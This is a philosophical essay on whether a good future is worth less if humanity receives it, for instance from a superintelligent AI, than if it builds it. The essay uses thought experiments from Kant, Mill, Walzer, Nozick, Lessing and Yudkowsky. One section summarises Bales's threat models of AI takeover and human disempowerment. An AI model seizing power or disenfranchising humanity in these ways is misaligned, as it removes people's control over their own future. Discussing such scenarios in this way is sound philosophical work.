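# Built or Given: Thought Experiments on Whether a Good Future Must Be Humanity's Own Work

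## A good future made by humanity and the same future given to it

Collective self-authorship means that a people, or humanity as a whole, shapes its own institutions, culture and future through its own choices and work. Many people think that this matters for its own sake, and therefore that a good future would be worth less if humanity received it from someone else. This belief bears on old arguments about foreign intervention and benevolent rulers, and on more recent ones about advanced artificial intelligence, which might one day be able to supply such a future.

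Comparing two imagined worlds makes the belief explicit. In the first, people have conquered most diseases and ended poverty and war, and art and science flourish. This took them centuries, with failed constitutions and many quarrels along the way. The second world has the same hospitals, wealth, peace, music and textbooks, but a benevolent and far more capable agent put all of it in place in a single year. The first world is a built utopia, and the second is a given utopia.

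Many people who compare the two utopias judge the built one better, although both worlds contain the same things. Perhaps the history of a good state of affairs adds to its worth, in which case self-authorship has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Or perhaps people assume that the given utopia might break or come with conditions, as ordinary gifts do, and would drop their preference if they could set those assumptions aside.

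Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, comes close to this comparison in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture, the spacefaring society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health and lack nothing, while artificial superintelligences called Minds run their ships and cities. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the Culture without the Minds but with the same technology, lifespan, wealth and freedom, and he expects them to prefer it. An imagined opponent objects that the rest would be impossible without the Minds. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds are then a drawback that people accept to get the rest, so the opponent has conceded the preference.

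That is a fair answer to someone who calls the comparison idle, but it leaves open what the preference is for. In Banks's world the Minds are still around, and they both outshine everyone and run the society. A reader might wish them gone for either reason and have no view about who built the Culture.

Other statements of the judgment combine several reasons in the same way. A forum post, *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, complains that the Minds have absolute control and treat humans more like pets than independent agents. This is a complaint about the power the Minds hold now. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing whether AI models follow written rules of behaviour, includes a sample question from a user who wonders whether it would be so bad if superintelligent systems took over human affairs, since they would probably make better decisions. The reply that the paper marks as good appeals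 to autonomy, diversity of values and resilience. But resilience is an arrangement's ability to survive shocks, and a world could be very resilient without its people having made it.

The review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses whether life would become boring and meaningless if a benevolent superintelligence had removed every problem. Humanity would face the same boredom if it had removed every problem itself, so boredom cannot be what distinguishes a future humanity made from one it was given.

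### Authorship of a life and authorship of a history

The language of authorship comes from the philosophy of individual freedom. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz called the autonomous person "part author of his own life". *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra 2016) explains that autonomy in Raz's primary sense is an achievement, which a whole life has because of how the person came to live it. Autonomy can also mean a capacity, which requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation, but Raz thought the capacity valuable only because its exercise is. Two lives could therefore contain the same events and differ in autonomy, as when one woman becomes a doctor after weighing several careers and another becomes one because her father manipulated her at every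 major decision.

Raz's idea that an autonomous person is "part author" of her life makes the value of a life depend partly on its history, but it explains the preference for the built utopia less well than it seems to. Someone who is only part author of her life can still receive very large gifts, since nobody chooses her parents, her native language or her century. Raz objected to the subjection of one person's will to another's. Burra reports his view that two situations of choice can be identical except that one results from somebody's deliberate interference and the other from natural conditions, and that only the interference always invades autonomy. A gift need not interfere with anyone's will, so anyone who uses Raz to argue against the given utopia has to show that this gift does.

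Raz's view also affects how to describe the two cases. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall distinguishes autonomy as an ideal of excellence, which might add nothing to a person's welfare, from autonomy as a component of well-being, which is his own concern. If autonomy is a component of well-being, and the people of the given utopia have less of it, then the two worlds are not equally good for the people in them, even if they match in health. So it is safer to say that the worlds are alike in health, wealth, peace, art and knowledge, and to leave open whether they are alike in welfare. A smaller dispute concerns the centuries of failure in the built utopia. Raz held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of the good and that bad options add nothing to it, which implies that the tyrannies the builders could have chosen but didn't contribute nothing to the worth of what they made. *Revisiting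 Raz on Autonomy*, a later reassessment, finds these claims too strong, and if it is right, those rejected tyrannies might contribute something.

The question is harder for a people than for a person. A person makes the decisions and lives the life that results, but a people has no single will, and its members die and leave their work to others. A girl born into the last generation of the built utopia did nothing to bring it about. She has the same schools, friends and careers to choose from as her counterpart in the given utopia, and she may be part author of her life to the same degree. If the worlds still differ in worth, the difference has to lie in what humanity did, and she shares in that only as a member of humanity.

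Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) is an early and uncompromising statement that humanity should owe its perfection to itself. According to its third proposition, Nature willed that human beings should produce for themselves everything beyond the mechanical ordering of their animal existence, and should enjoy no happiness or perfection except what they had created by their own reason. Kant argued that Nature does nothing in vain. It gave human beings reason, free will and hands, but not the bull's horns or the lion's claws, so it must have meant them to find food, shelter, safety, insight and even goodness of heart by their own efforts, without instruction in ready-made knowledge. It was as if Nature wanted the human being to have sole credit for whatever he achieved, and aimed "more at his rational self-esteem than at his well-being".

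Few readers now will accept the argument, since natural selection explains hands without anyone having intended them. The value judgment could still be right. Kant thought people should make themselves worthy of well-being through their own actions, and a given utopia would not meet that demand even if it never broke down and its giver never asked for anything in return. If he was right, improving the terms of the gift could not answer the objection.

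Two parts of Kant's argument raise problems for the idea that humanity can be the author of its own future. First, he found it strange that the early generations should toil on a building that only the last would be lucky enough to live in. He explained this by saying that individuals die while the species is immortal, which amounts to crediting the species. The people who live in the finished building have still received it from others, much as the people of the given utopia have. Second, he held that the builders did not intend the result, because vanity, greed and rivalry drove them towards a goal that none of them knew. On Raz's account, by contrast, people become authors of their lives through successive decisions. An admirer of the built utopia has to choose between these two views of authorship. If unplanned labour is enough, humanity can be the author of a future that nobody aimed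 at. If authorship takes decisions, much of human history fails to qualify, and the built utopia has to be more deliberate than anything people have yet managed.

Kant came close to discussing a given utopia in another passage. In his sixth proposition, he says that human beings need a master to restrain them, that they can find one only in the human race, and that this master will need a master in turn. He concluded that a perfectly just constitution was out of reach. A just and powerful outsider would remove the obstacle, but in the fifth proposition Kant requires humankind to reach this goal itself. Together, the two passages suggest that people could not make a perfect constitution themselves, and that Kant would have preferred an imperfect one of their own to a perfect one given to them.

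### What usually comes with a gift

A confound here is a feature that usually accompanies gifts and could explain why people object to them even if self-authorship did not matter. Four confounds come up repeatedly.

Fragility is the likelihood that the gift will fail and nobody will be able to repair it. A charity installs an electric pump in a village and leaves, and when the pump breaks, no one there knows how to fix it. Dependence is a continuing need for the giver. A man whose parents have always paid his rent has a good flat only as long as they keep paying, and he doesn't know how to earn the rent himself. Distrust is suspicion of the giver's motives. A town accepts a free telephone exchange from a hostile neighbouring state, and the lines work well, but people speak carefully on them because they suspect the state is listening. Loss of control means that somebody else makes the decisions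 about the gift. An uncle buys a couple a house but keeps the deed, so they have to ask him before they knock down a wall.

These are good reasons to be wary of a gift, but they don't show that making something oneself has value. The pump might have been unbreakable, and things people build themselves can have the same faults. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that human civilisations have fallen because ambitious people wrecked them in pursuit of glory, and that the Culture's humans need the Minds to protect them. If the commenter is right, a given utopia could be sturdier than one humanity built, and a person who cared only about fragility should prefer it.

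A component, unlike a confound, is part of what self-authorship is, so removing it also removes self-authorship. Fragility, dependence and distrust look like confounds. Loss of control is harder to classify because the phrase covers several things.

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. He asks what would follow if AI systems with no concern for human flourishing seized power, but his definitions also fit a giver who cares about it. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. As an example of legitimate power, Bales borrows the case of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to construct a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

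Incapacitation is the easiest problem for a benevolent gift to avoid, and such a gift normally makes people more capable. In another of Bales's examples, someone who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. If humanity were given a utopia, its health and wealth would let people do more with their days, although people who had forgotten how to farm would be in trouble if the supplies stopped.

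A giver who never orders people around after making the gift avoids domination in the active sense, the sense Bales examines. On Philip Pettit's theory, however, anyone who can interfere with people at will dominates them, even without ever doing so. To avoid domination in this sense, the giver would have to leave or accept a human check on that power.

Disenfranchisement is the hardest kind of disempowerment to avoid. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. These humans live well, and nobody need be pushing them around, but they have no say in events on the largest scale. The recipients of a given utopia could be better off than that, since a giver who departs leaves every later decision to them. But the giver has already decided what the schools would teach and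 how the constitution would divide power, and people who amend these things later are revising someone else's work. This remaining disenfranchisement looks like a component of lacking collective self-authorship, because having had no hand in shaping one's world is very nearly what that lack means. Whether it is bad is a separate question. Bales mostly sets aside how undesirable each kind of disempowerment would be, and he leaves somewhat open whether the people who keep the Earth count as disempowered at all.

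### The features that can vary

Philosophers have used imaginary gifts in their arguments before. Michael Walzer, for example, imagined a chemical that would turn Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. When the imagined gift is a utopia, it can vary in at least seven ways while the health, wealth, peace, art and knowledge stay the same.

| Feature | One version of the gift | Another version |
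|---|---|---|
| What arrives | Finished results | Knowledge or tools |
| Understanding | Nobody can say how it works | People understand it |
| Undoing | It is permanent | People can reverse it |
| Power afterwards | The giver stays in charge | The giver leaves or answers to people |
| Consent | It arrives unasked | People asked for it |
| Direction | The giver follows its own plan | The giver follows a human plan |
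| Origin of the giver | A stranger to humanity | A human creation, or enhanced humans |

For most of history these thought experiments were fables, since nobody could have handed humanity a finished civilisation. AI has made them practical. *Does meaning require authorship?*, a short blog post, replies to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The post treats it as easy to believe that AI will bring abundance, and asks whether humans could then still shape history or only watch it. Yudkowsky asks designers whether human beings should grow gradually in intelligence and then decide what sort of galaxy to create, or whether a superintelligence should decide for them.

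Humanity may never be offered such a future. Bales regards the case for extremely powerful AI as speculative, and he reports the argument that giving such systems desirable goals requires solving open technical problems. A designer who solved them would have to decide, before switching the system on, how much of the work it should finish and how much it should leave to people.

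## How changing one feature of a case can show what we value

A woman prefers her grandmother's bread to the bakery's. It is fresher and less salty, and her grandmother made it. To find out whether she cares who made it, she can compare two loaves that are equally fresh and equally salty, one from her grandmother and one from the bakery. Philosophers do the same with actions, institutions and whole worlds. They change one feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the judgment changes.

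The philosopher G. E. Moore gave this procedure an early and very strict form in *Principia Ethica* (1903). To separate things that are good in themselves from things that are good only for what they lead to, he imagined a thing in complete isolation and asked what it would be worth then. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had claimed that nobody would think beauty worth producing unless human beings might contemplate it. Moore imagined two worlds that no human being has ever seen or ever will. One was full of mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, as beautiful as anyone could wish, and the other was a single heap of filth. He still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and he concluded that beauty has some value of its own.

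He admitted that nobody was ever likely to face this choice, but thought this didn't matter because what is good in itself is a different question from what people can bring about. So a reader who is sure that nobody will ever hand humanity a finished civilisation can still ask how good it would be.

Self-authorship is harder to isolate than beauty because a people has to author something, such as a constitution or a way of farming. Without a product, all that is left to evaluate is a long effort that came to nothing, and few would want that for its own sake. But Moore explained why this would not settle the value of authorship. He held that the value of a whole can differ greatly from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes "organic". His example was seeing a beautiful object. The object has comparatively little value if nobody sees it, and consciousness on its own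 may also have very little, yet the two together are very good. Likewise, the making of a world might be worth nothing apart from the world and still add a good deal to it. So to find out whether authorship matters, we have to compare whole worlds that have it with whole worlds that lack it.

### Liberty that others win for a people

John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that, as a general rule, a free country should not help another people overthrow its own native rulers. He thought the only real test of a people's fitness for popular government was whether enough of them would brave labour and danger to win it. He knew the objection that people cannot learn the virtues of free citizens under a despot and so must first be free. He would have accepted it if intervention really gave them freedom, but he thought liberty bestowed by others would have "nothing real,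 nothing permanent", because whoever controlled the executive and the public revenue would soon abolish the new institutions or keep them as empty forms. He thought a struggle protects against this because people become attached to what they have fought for and learn to put their country's interest above their own.

Nearly all of this argument is about fragility, though it can sound like a defence of self-authorship. Mill himself changes one feature of the case, the identity of the oppressor. When a foreign power rules a people, or foreign arms keep a native tyrant in place, he says the reasons against intervening no longer exist. The people may love freedom and be capable of keeping it, and still lose to a much larger army. His example is Hungary, whose rebels seemed likely to defeat Austria until Russia sent troops. He thought it would have been honourable for England to declare that if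 Russia helped Austria, England would help Hungary. One could reply that English help would only have cancelled out Russian help, so the Hungarians would still have won their freedom themselves. But Mill's reason is that such help restores the balance of forces on which the permanent maintenance of freedom depends, which is a claim about whether freedom will last.

A less attractive part of the essay supports the same conclusion. Mill confined his rule to "civilized" peoples, and he thought those he called barbarians had no rights as nations except to treatment that would prepare them to become nations. This view is objectionable, as is the colonial rule it served, but it implies that outsiders can prepare a people for freedom. That would be an odd view for someone who thought that a people freeing itself had final value.

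Still, "nothing real" adds something to "nothing permanent". On Mill's account, a people is free only if neither its rulers nor any party could compel it to be otherwise. If foreigners set up a parliament for people who don't care about it, those people are not yet free, even while the parliament is open. A giver could answer Mill only by supplying the will to be free along with the institutions.

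### The Swedish chemical

Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, imagined a gift that includes the will. Michael Walzer, a political theorist, was answering four critics of his book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in which he had argued that foreigners must usually respect even a tyrannical state's independence. Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban objected that this put the rights of states above the rights of individuals. Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a government that already deprives its citizens of their rights could deprive them of anything more. Luban wanted to permit wars in defence of basic rights to security and subsistence, so long as the costs were proportionate. Any real war raises the question of its costs, so Walzer designed a case without them.

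Walzer imagines an Algeria where revolutionaries have promised a secular democracy with equal rights for all. Their infighting instead produces a brutal military dictatorship and religious "republic" that puts women back under patriarchal authority. The regime nevertheless has deep roots in Algerian history and religion. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if put in the Algerian water supply, would turn the whole population into Swedish-style social democrats. It would wipe out their old political and religious culture without leaving them any sense of loss, and give them the knowledge, capacity and will to create a regime that respects civil liberties and treats women as equals. Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better than what the Algerians have, but he is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. He argues that the Algerians' religion and politics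 have value for them, and that outsiders' judgments cannot override that value.

The case removes many objectionable features. Nobody fights or dies. The Algerians end up wanting their new institutions and knowing how to run them, so Mill's worry about liberty that nobody will defend no longer applies, and the Swedes need not stay to supervise. But at least four objectionable features remain. No Algerian asked for the chemical, outsiders administer it, it erases a culture, and it changes the minds of the people it is meant to benefit, presumably without their knowledge. The last would be enough to condemn the act even if no people's history were at stake. A man who secretly drugs his brother's coffee to make him kinder has done something badly wrong, but it would be strange to call it a violation of collective self-determination.

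Small changes to the case help to separate these features. If an Algerian ministry dosed the water instead of foreigners, most people would probably object just as much. If the Algerians voted for the chemical after years of public argument, the objection would weaken, although some people would still regret the end of the old culture. If the Swedes left everyone's mind alone and simply provided a good constitution, fair courts and honest police, the case would be the closest of the three to a given utopia. But Mill's worry would return, because nobody would have supplied the will to keep these institutions going. Walzer avoided that fragility by having the chemical change people's minds, which raises a different objection.

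Walzer's critics could also agree with him in rejecting the chemical, because they can treat rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person. On that view, the Swedes violate the Algerians' rights by drugging them, however well things turn out. Walzer instead attributes to his critics a "utilitarianism of rights", a phrase he borrows from Wasserstrom, on which the aim is for as many people as possible to enjoy their rights. Someone with that aim would have to approve of the chemical, which violates each person's rights once but secures the whole population's rights for good. So the case is a good argument against maximising rights, but it gives no separate reason to think it valuable for a people to make its own institutions.

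The Nicaraguan revolution, which Walzer discusses, is a better case for that conclusion. The Sandinista rebels were defeated in September 1978 and overthrew the Somoza government in the summer of 1979. Luban thought foreigners should have rescued them the first time. Walzer points out that between the two campaigns the rebels negotiated a broader alliance, and that to get it they had to commit themselves fairly explicitly to a certain kind of regime. A rescue would have cut this bargaining short, and the intervening state and its favourite faction would have decided what came next. No chemical interferes with anyone's mind in this case, but the rescue would have changed the outcome as well as the process. To test the process alone, suppose the rescuers had installed exactly the regime that the bargaining produced, with the same commitments. Walzer would probably still count this as a loss,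 because he writes that self-determination has value as a process even when the outcome is unjust. A reader who sees no loss learns that she valued the bargaining for its results.

Beitz, who like Luban and Doppelt had published a rejoinder in 1980, returned to the dispute in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009). He identified collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's position and stressed how far that position was from the traditional idea of a society of states. In 1979 he had classed Walzer's theory as an example of "the morality of states", and he now thought this had obscured the distinctions he wanted to draw. That somewhat weakens the charge of statism. But Beitz also found an ambiguity in one of Walzer's main ideas, the "fit" between a community and its government. Sometimes fit is what makes a government legitimate, sometimes it is something foreigners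 must presume, and sometimes it is a fact that can hold even of an objectively illegitimate state.

The chemical makes this ambiguity more awkward. Once the Algerians have drunk it, a Swedish-style regime will fit them very well, so if fit were all that mattered, the Swedes would only have replaced one fitting regime with another. Walzer says that the repressive state is the only kind the Algerians are likely to call their own, but after the chemical they would call the new one their own too. He needs something that the new regime lacks, most obviously a history in which Algerians, with their own beliefs and quarrels, brought it about. Such a history is at least a large part of collective self-authorship. It does not require that anyone chose the regime from a range of options, since Walzer holds that no people has ever chosen its institutions that way. On this point, he is closer to Kant's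 account of authorship than to Raz's.

### The same feature in different company

Even if a built world and a given world differed only in their source, it would be unclear how much we could conclude from comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* takes its classic example of this kind of argument from the philosopher James Rachels, who wrote about euthanasia in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought that Smith had behaved no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a killing is worse, something else about it must make it so.

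Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that it assumes a factor that matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This assumes that the status of an act is a sum, to which each factor adds or subtracts a separate amount. Kagan replied that someone might find another pair, also differing only in killing and letting die, where the killing seems far worse. The same method would then prove both that killing is worse and that it is not. He also saw no obvious reason why factors should add up rather than multiply or combine in some other way. Roy Perrett's 1996 article on killing and letting die still defends Rachels's conclusion by the same kind of argument, according to its abstract on PhilArchive.

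One imaginary person's ratings of four worlds, each scored out of 100, show how the problem affects the two utopias.

| | Built | Given | Cost of being given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Fragile | 70 | 40 | 30 |

If being built added a fixed amount to any world's worth, the two numbers in the last column would be the same. Someone who looked only at the first row would say that the source hardly matters. From the second row, she might conclude that being built accounts for over two fifths of the built world's worth. Being built doesn't multiply worth by a fixed factor either, since the built world is worth about 1.06 times the given one in the first row and 1.75 times in the second. The average of the last column, 17.5, depends entirely on which worlds she included.

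People could give the ratings in this table for different reasons. One person might think that a people who built their own institutions will know how to repair them, so a fragile built world would survive a crisis that would destroy a fragile gift. In that case, most of the 30 points are for the ability to repair, a confound that describing both worlds as "fragile" did not remove. Another might think it is better for a people to be ruined by its own mistakes than by a stranger's, so that authorship matters most when things go wrong. A third might care about the source equally in both rows but have little room to show it near the top of a scale that stops at 100. All three would give the same ratings, and only further cases or questions could tell them apart. The table does support the modest conclusion that the source, or something that varies with it, matters to this person in both settings.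 Equal scores for the two robust worlds would not have shown that the source never matters.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that the fault lies with a naive rule for adding values, which counts overlapping parts twice. Under this rule, the value of two propositions being true together is the sum of their separate values, or v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y). If Y is X again, then v(X) = 2v(X), so everything is worth zero. Brown shows that if people add only parts that do not overlap, they can represent almost any set of judgments about wholes as sums.

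His repair works on the invented ratings. The parts that don't overlap are denials, such as "this is not a world that is both given and fragile". That denial is worth 58⅓, the denial of the built, fragile world 28⅓, of the given, robust world 8⅓, and of the built, robust world 3⅓. Each world makes the other three denials true, so the built, robust world is worth 58⅓ + 28⅓ + 8⅓ = 95, and the other three ratings can be recovered the same way. But the parts get their values from the ratings, so nobody could use them to predict a rating they didn't already have. This would not trouble Brown. He thinks that only things that can exist on their own have values that matter in practice, and he compares other features to being red, which nothing can be without being some particular shade. On that view, being built has no single value, because no world is merely built.

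### Readers who do not believe the description

A reader can agree to suppose that a utopia given to humanity will never fail and still half expect it to. A reader who doesn't care who made a robust utopia would rate a truly robust gift at 95, the same as the built one. But gifts she has known have sometimes broken, so without noticing it she assumes a one-in-eleven chance that this one is fragile, and she would rate a fragile gift at 40. Her rating is then 10/11 × 95 + 1/11 × 40 = 90. This doubt alone could explain the five-point gap in the first row of the table.

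One way to look for such doubts is to ask the reader what she expects the given world to be like in a hundred years. It may also help to explain why the gift is robust, by describing details such as the spare parts and the training, since people are more likely to believe an explanation of how something works than a bare assurance. The reader may also trust the built world too easily, so it needs the same question and the same kind of explanation. These steps may not work. Moore was entitled to compare worlds that could never exist, but he had to assume that his readers could do so without imagining a human observer.

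The same difficulty affects judgments of value. Walzer says the force of his argument depends on readers ranking Swedish social democracy far above the Algerian regime. A reader who ranks them equally will reject the chemical because it brings no improvement, which has nothing to do with self-determination. The stipulation that the Algerians will feel no loss is also weak, because readers can grieve for the old culture on their behalf and may take their own sadness for evidence that the Algerians have lost something.

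### Features that are part of authorship

The method also goes wrong if the feature being tested is part of authorship rather than a confound. Moore's distinction between means and parts makes this difference more precise. A good thing needs its means only causally, so it could exist without them under different laws of nature, but it could not conceivably exist without its parts. If we can coherently describe a people who authored their future without the feature, however unlikely such a people may be, the feature is not part of self-authorship.

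Durability is not part of authorship on this test. Mill conceded that even countries that had won their own freedom had no sure guarantee of keeping it, and he saw striking examples of failure in both the Old World and the New. So a people can author fragile institutions, and we can just as easily describe a people who were given durable ones. Choice is part of authorship on Raz's view, because a people author their institutions through their own choices, and we can't describe them doing that without choosing anything.

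Someone who mistakes a component of authorship for a confound can wrongly conclude that authorship doesn't matter. Suppose she wants to show that people object to the chemical only because it is used without consent. She lets the Algerians ask for Swedish help, and the objection weakens. She then drops the chemical and lets them specify what sort of regime they want, and the objection weakens further. Finally, she lets them debate and draft the constitution themselves, so that the Swedes only print it, and the objection disappears. She concludes that consent was the whole issue. But by the end the Algerians have written their own constitution, so someone who values self-authorship would have predicted the same result.

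It can be hard to tell which kind of feature one is dealing with, as in the exchange between Walzer and Doppelt. Doppelt argued that if a civil war's outcome merely reflects who has more soldiers, there is no more reason to call the war self-determination than to deny it that name just because foreign troops took part. Walzer answered that armies and police forces are social institutions. Their members come from the country's own families, villages and classes, and they won't fight at length for a regime that has no social support, whereas a foreign army's strength depends on another country's history. For Walzer, domestic origin is therefore at least a sign of self-determination, and perhaps part of it. Beitz objected that modern states are not relatively self-enclosed. Walzer replied that local politics still did most to decide a country's fate, citing Yugoslavia, Cuba and Iran.

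Domestic origin is not sufficient for self-authorship, since the ministry that doses Algeria's water is itself Algerian. It is harder to say whether domestic origin is necessary. If a parliament spent two years debating a neighbour's legal code and then adopted it with forty amendments, its members would have some claim to call the result their own, although nearly every clause came from abroad.

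## Being given knowledge, tools or finished results

Imagine a liver parasite that kills 20,000 people a year, and a benevolent visitor who could end the deaths in three ways. The visitor could explain how the parasite gets into liver cells, and researchers could work out a drug from that. It could hand over an instrument that shows whether a given compound kills the parasite and whether it harms the patient, and researchers could test compounds until they found the drug. Or it could hand over the finished pills. In all three cases, the same patients get the same pill.

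| Gift | What people still do | What they still decide | What they can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Design a drug, test it, make it and distribute it | Which weakness to attack, how much risk to accept in trials | They chase the wrong molecule for years or misread a trial |
| Instrument | Choose compounds to put in, then make and distribute the drug | What to try first, which diseases to use it on, when a drug is good enough | They never try the right compound, or they spend years on baldness |
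| Pills | Distribute them and take them | Who gets them first, whether to trust them | They leave the crates in a port or miss doses |

People given the explanation still have most of the science to do. With the instrument, they can find the drug without ever learning why it works. With the pills, the science is finished, but a health minister still has to get them to mountain villages before the rains.

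The three gifts would normally take different amounts of time to help patients. If turning the explanation into a drug took ten years, 200,000 people would die waiting for it, and nobody could reasonably ask them to die so that researchers could have the satisfaction of doing the work. To compare the gifts fairly, we have to assume that the pill reaches patients on the same day in each case.

### Lessing's choice

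In *A rejoinder* (*Eine Duplik*, 1778), written during a dispute over the Bible's account of the resurrection, the German dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him a choice. God held all truth in his right hand, and in his left only the constant drive to look for it, on condition that Lessing would always go wrong. Lessing wrote that he would humbly take the left hand, because the pure truth was for God alone.

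Lessing wrote that a person's worth lies in the honest effort to get at the truth. Pursuing truth enlarges people's powers, he argued, whereas possessing it makes them "inactive, lazy and proud" (*Philosophical and Theological Writings*, trans. H. B. Nisbet).

A gift may or may not make the person who receives it lazy or proud. A medical student who learns the cause of a disease from a textbook usually keeps working, and few people are proud of knowing what they read in a textbook. If laziness and pride were Lessing's only reasons, he should accept the truth from a God who could also keep him modest and busy. The growth of a person's powers is partly an effect of this kind too, since God could presumably enlarge them directly. Lessing's claim about worth is different because, like Kant's demand that people make themselves worthy of well-being, it would still apply however good the gift was.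 But it concerns the worth of the person who searches, and it doesn't follow that a world is worse because some of the things in it came from elsewhere.

Lessing's choice is a severe test because it comes with the condition that he would always go wrong, which takes away the reward of finding anything. The equivalent choice for the liver disease would be between the pills and a search that never leads to a cure, and choosing the search would be monstrous. Lessing could accept a lifetime of error for himself, but the patients would stay ill for the sake of somebody else's self-improvement.

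Lessing's reasons also fit knowledge better than pills. He thought people had to earn religious truth for themselves. According to *The Religious Beliefs of the Educated Classes in Protestant Germany*, he held that a man who didn't was merely the recipient of someone else's belief. A belief taken on trust may well be defective as a belief, but a pill kills the parasite just as well when the patient takes it on trust.

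Two years later, in *The Education of the Human Race*, Lessing was much friendlier to gifts of knowledge. Leonard De Moor's *The Problem of Revelation in Eighteenth-Century Germany* (1967) reproduces the main steps of the argument. Lessing compared divine revelation to a child's education. He argued that revelation gives humanity nothing that reason could not have reached alone, but gives the most important things earlier. Without it, people might have wandered in error for millions of years.

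The teacher has to follow a suitable order, not hurry the pupil, and take the primer away in time, because a child who stays with it too long reads more into it than it contains and acquires a petty, hairsplitting understanding. The pupil also has to do some of the work. Lessing thought that even if the first man had received the idea of a single God, he could not have kept it clear for long, because he had not gained it by thinking, and so people came to worship many gods. Revealed truths help humanity only once people have turned them into truths of reason. This worry is close to Mill's worry about liberty that foreigners have won for a people, and it is mostly that what people are given may not last.

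So Lessing refused the truth when it would have ended his search but welcomed it when it gave humanity a start. The same distinction applies to results. One cure leaves researchers plenty of other diseases to work on, and healthy people have more energy for that work. If the visitor delivered every cure and every other useful thing, the gift would be much more like the one in God's right hand, and people might become lazy because there was nothing they needed to do.

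### Nozick's result machine

In "The Experience Machine", a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined somebody who could have every result without doing anything. He began with a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. He thought readers would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as though they had done them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person and stay open to a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

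To meet these complaints, he then imagined a transformation machine, which turns its user into the sort of person she would like to be. He thought that nobody would use it and then climb into the tank. He suggested that people might also want to make a difference in the world, so he imagined a result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce" and adds to any joint project whatever its user would have contributed.

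Suppose a researcher would have found a liver drug after six years. The result machine produces exactly the same drug for her, and patients who take it really recover. If she is reluctant to use the machine, a dislike of illusion cannot explain it, because nobody deceives her. A worry that the world will turn out worse cannot explain it either, because the result is the same. The machine changes only whether she does the work, so it is a cleaner test of whether that matters than most imaginary gifts.

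Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. In 1974 he suggested that perhaps people want to live, in the active sense of the verb, in contact with reality. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he added that people want to explore reality, alter it and create new things themselves. He thought this connection to reality was important whether or not anybody wanted it, and that people want it because it is important, so he was claiming that it has final value. In the same passage he supposed that friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supplied the experience machines, so that nobody would have to stay unplugged to help others. This also removes distrust of the giver as a reason to refuse the machines.

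How far the result machine supports Nozick's claim depends on how much its user leaves to it. If she uses it once, to get the liver drug today, she prevents six years of deaths, and refusing so that she could find the drug herself would be selfish. If she would have to use it for everything, she may refuse because she would be bored or lose her abilities, and then her refusal doesn't show that authorship matters for its own sake. Nozick's best case is between these two, where a person stays occupied and capable but gets the main achievements of her life from the machine. Many people would still think that she had lost something.

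Some results include a person's own action, so no machine could produce them for her. A drug is the same drug whoever discovers it, but a machine could not make it true that she ran a marathon or sat up with a sick friend. People would therefore still have much of what they care about doing, however many cures machines gave them.

This limits what the result machine implies about a given utopia. The machine takes over one person's life, while the giver of a utopia supplies the hospitals and courts, and people still raise children and run marathons. Nozick's reluctance extends to this case only if building institutions is part of humanity's life in the way that a career is part of a researcher's. That may be right, but most people had no part in writing the constitution they live under, and they don't usually feel that someone else has lived their lives for them.

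### Help that steers the outcome

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky tries to say when helping someone becomes running their life. On his account, people live by their own strength when they steer their future towards what they prefer and understand something of how their actions lead to the results. A helper also steers their future, in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave people a lot of room to steer for themselves, because they cannot foresee everything or take every opportunity the person could have taken, but a much more intelligent helper might leave none.

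Help can go wrong in two ways. It may be so strong that the outcome no longer depends on the person's own choices, or people may believe it is so reliable that they stop making an effort, as some heirs to large trust funds do. A helper could prevent the loss of effort by lying about how reliable its help is. Yudkowsky rejects this because he wants to actually steer his own life, not just believe that he does. Nozick gives a similar reason for staying out of the experience machine.

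He illustrates the loss of influence with money. A very powerful AI forecasts that a man will earn $999,750. To ensure that he has at least $1,000,000, it gives him $250 and leaves. The man seems to have earned 99.975 per cent of the total himself. But if he had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the whole million. His work therefore affects the total only if he earns more than $1,000,000.

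Now suppose the AI gives him a million dollars no matter how much he is going to earn. He ends up with $1,000,000 + e, here $1,999,750, and every dollar he earns is an extra dollar. The AI has given him 4,000 times as much and interfered less with his life.

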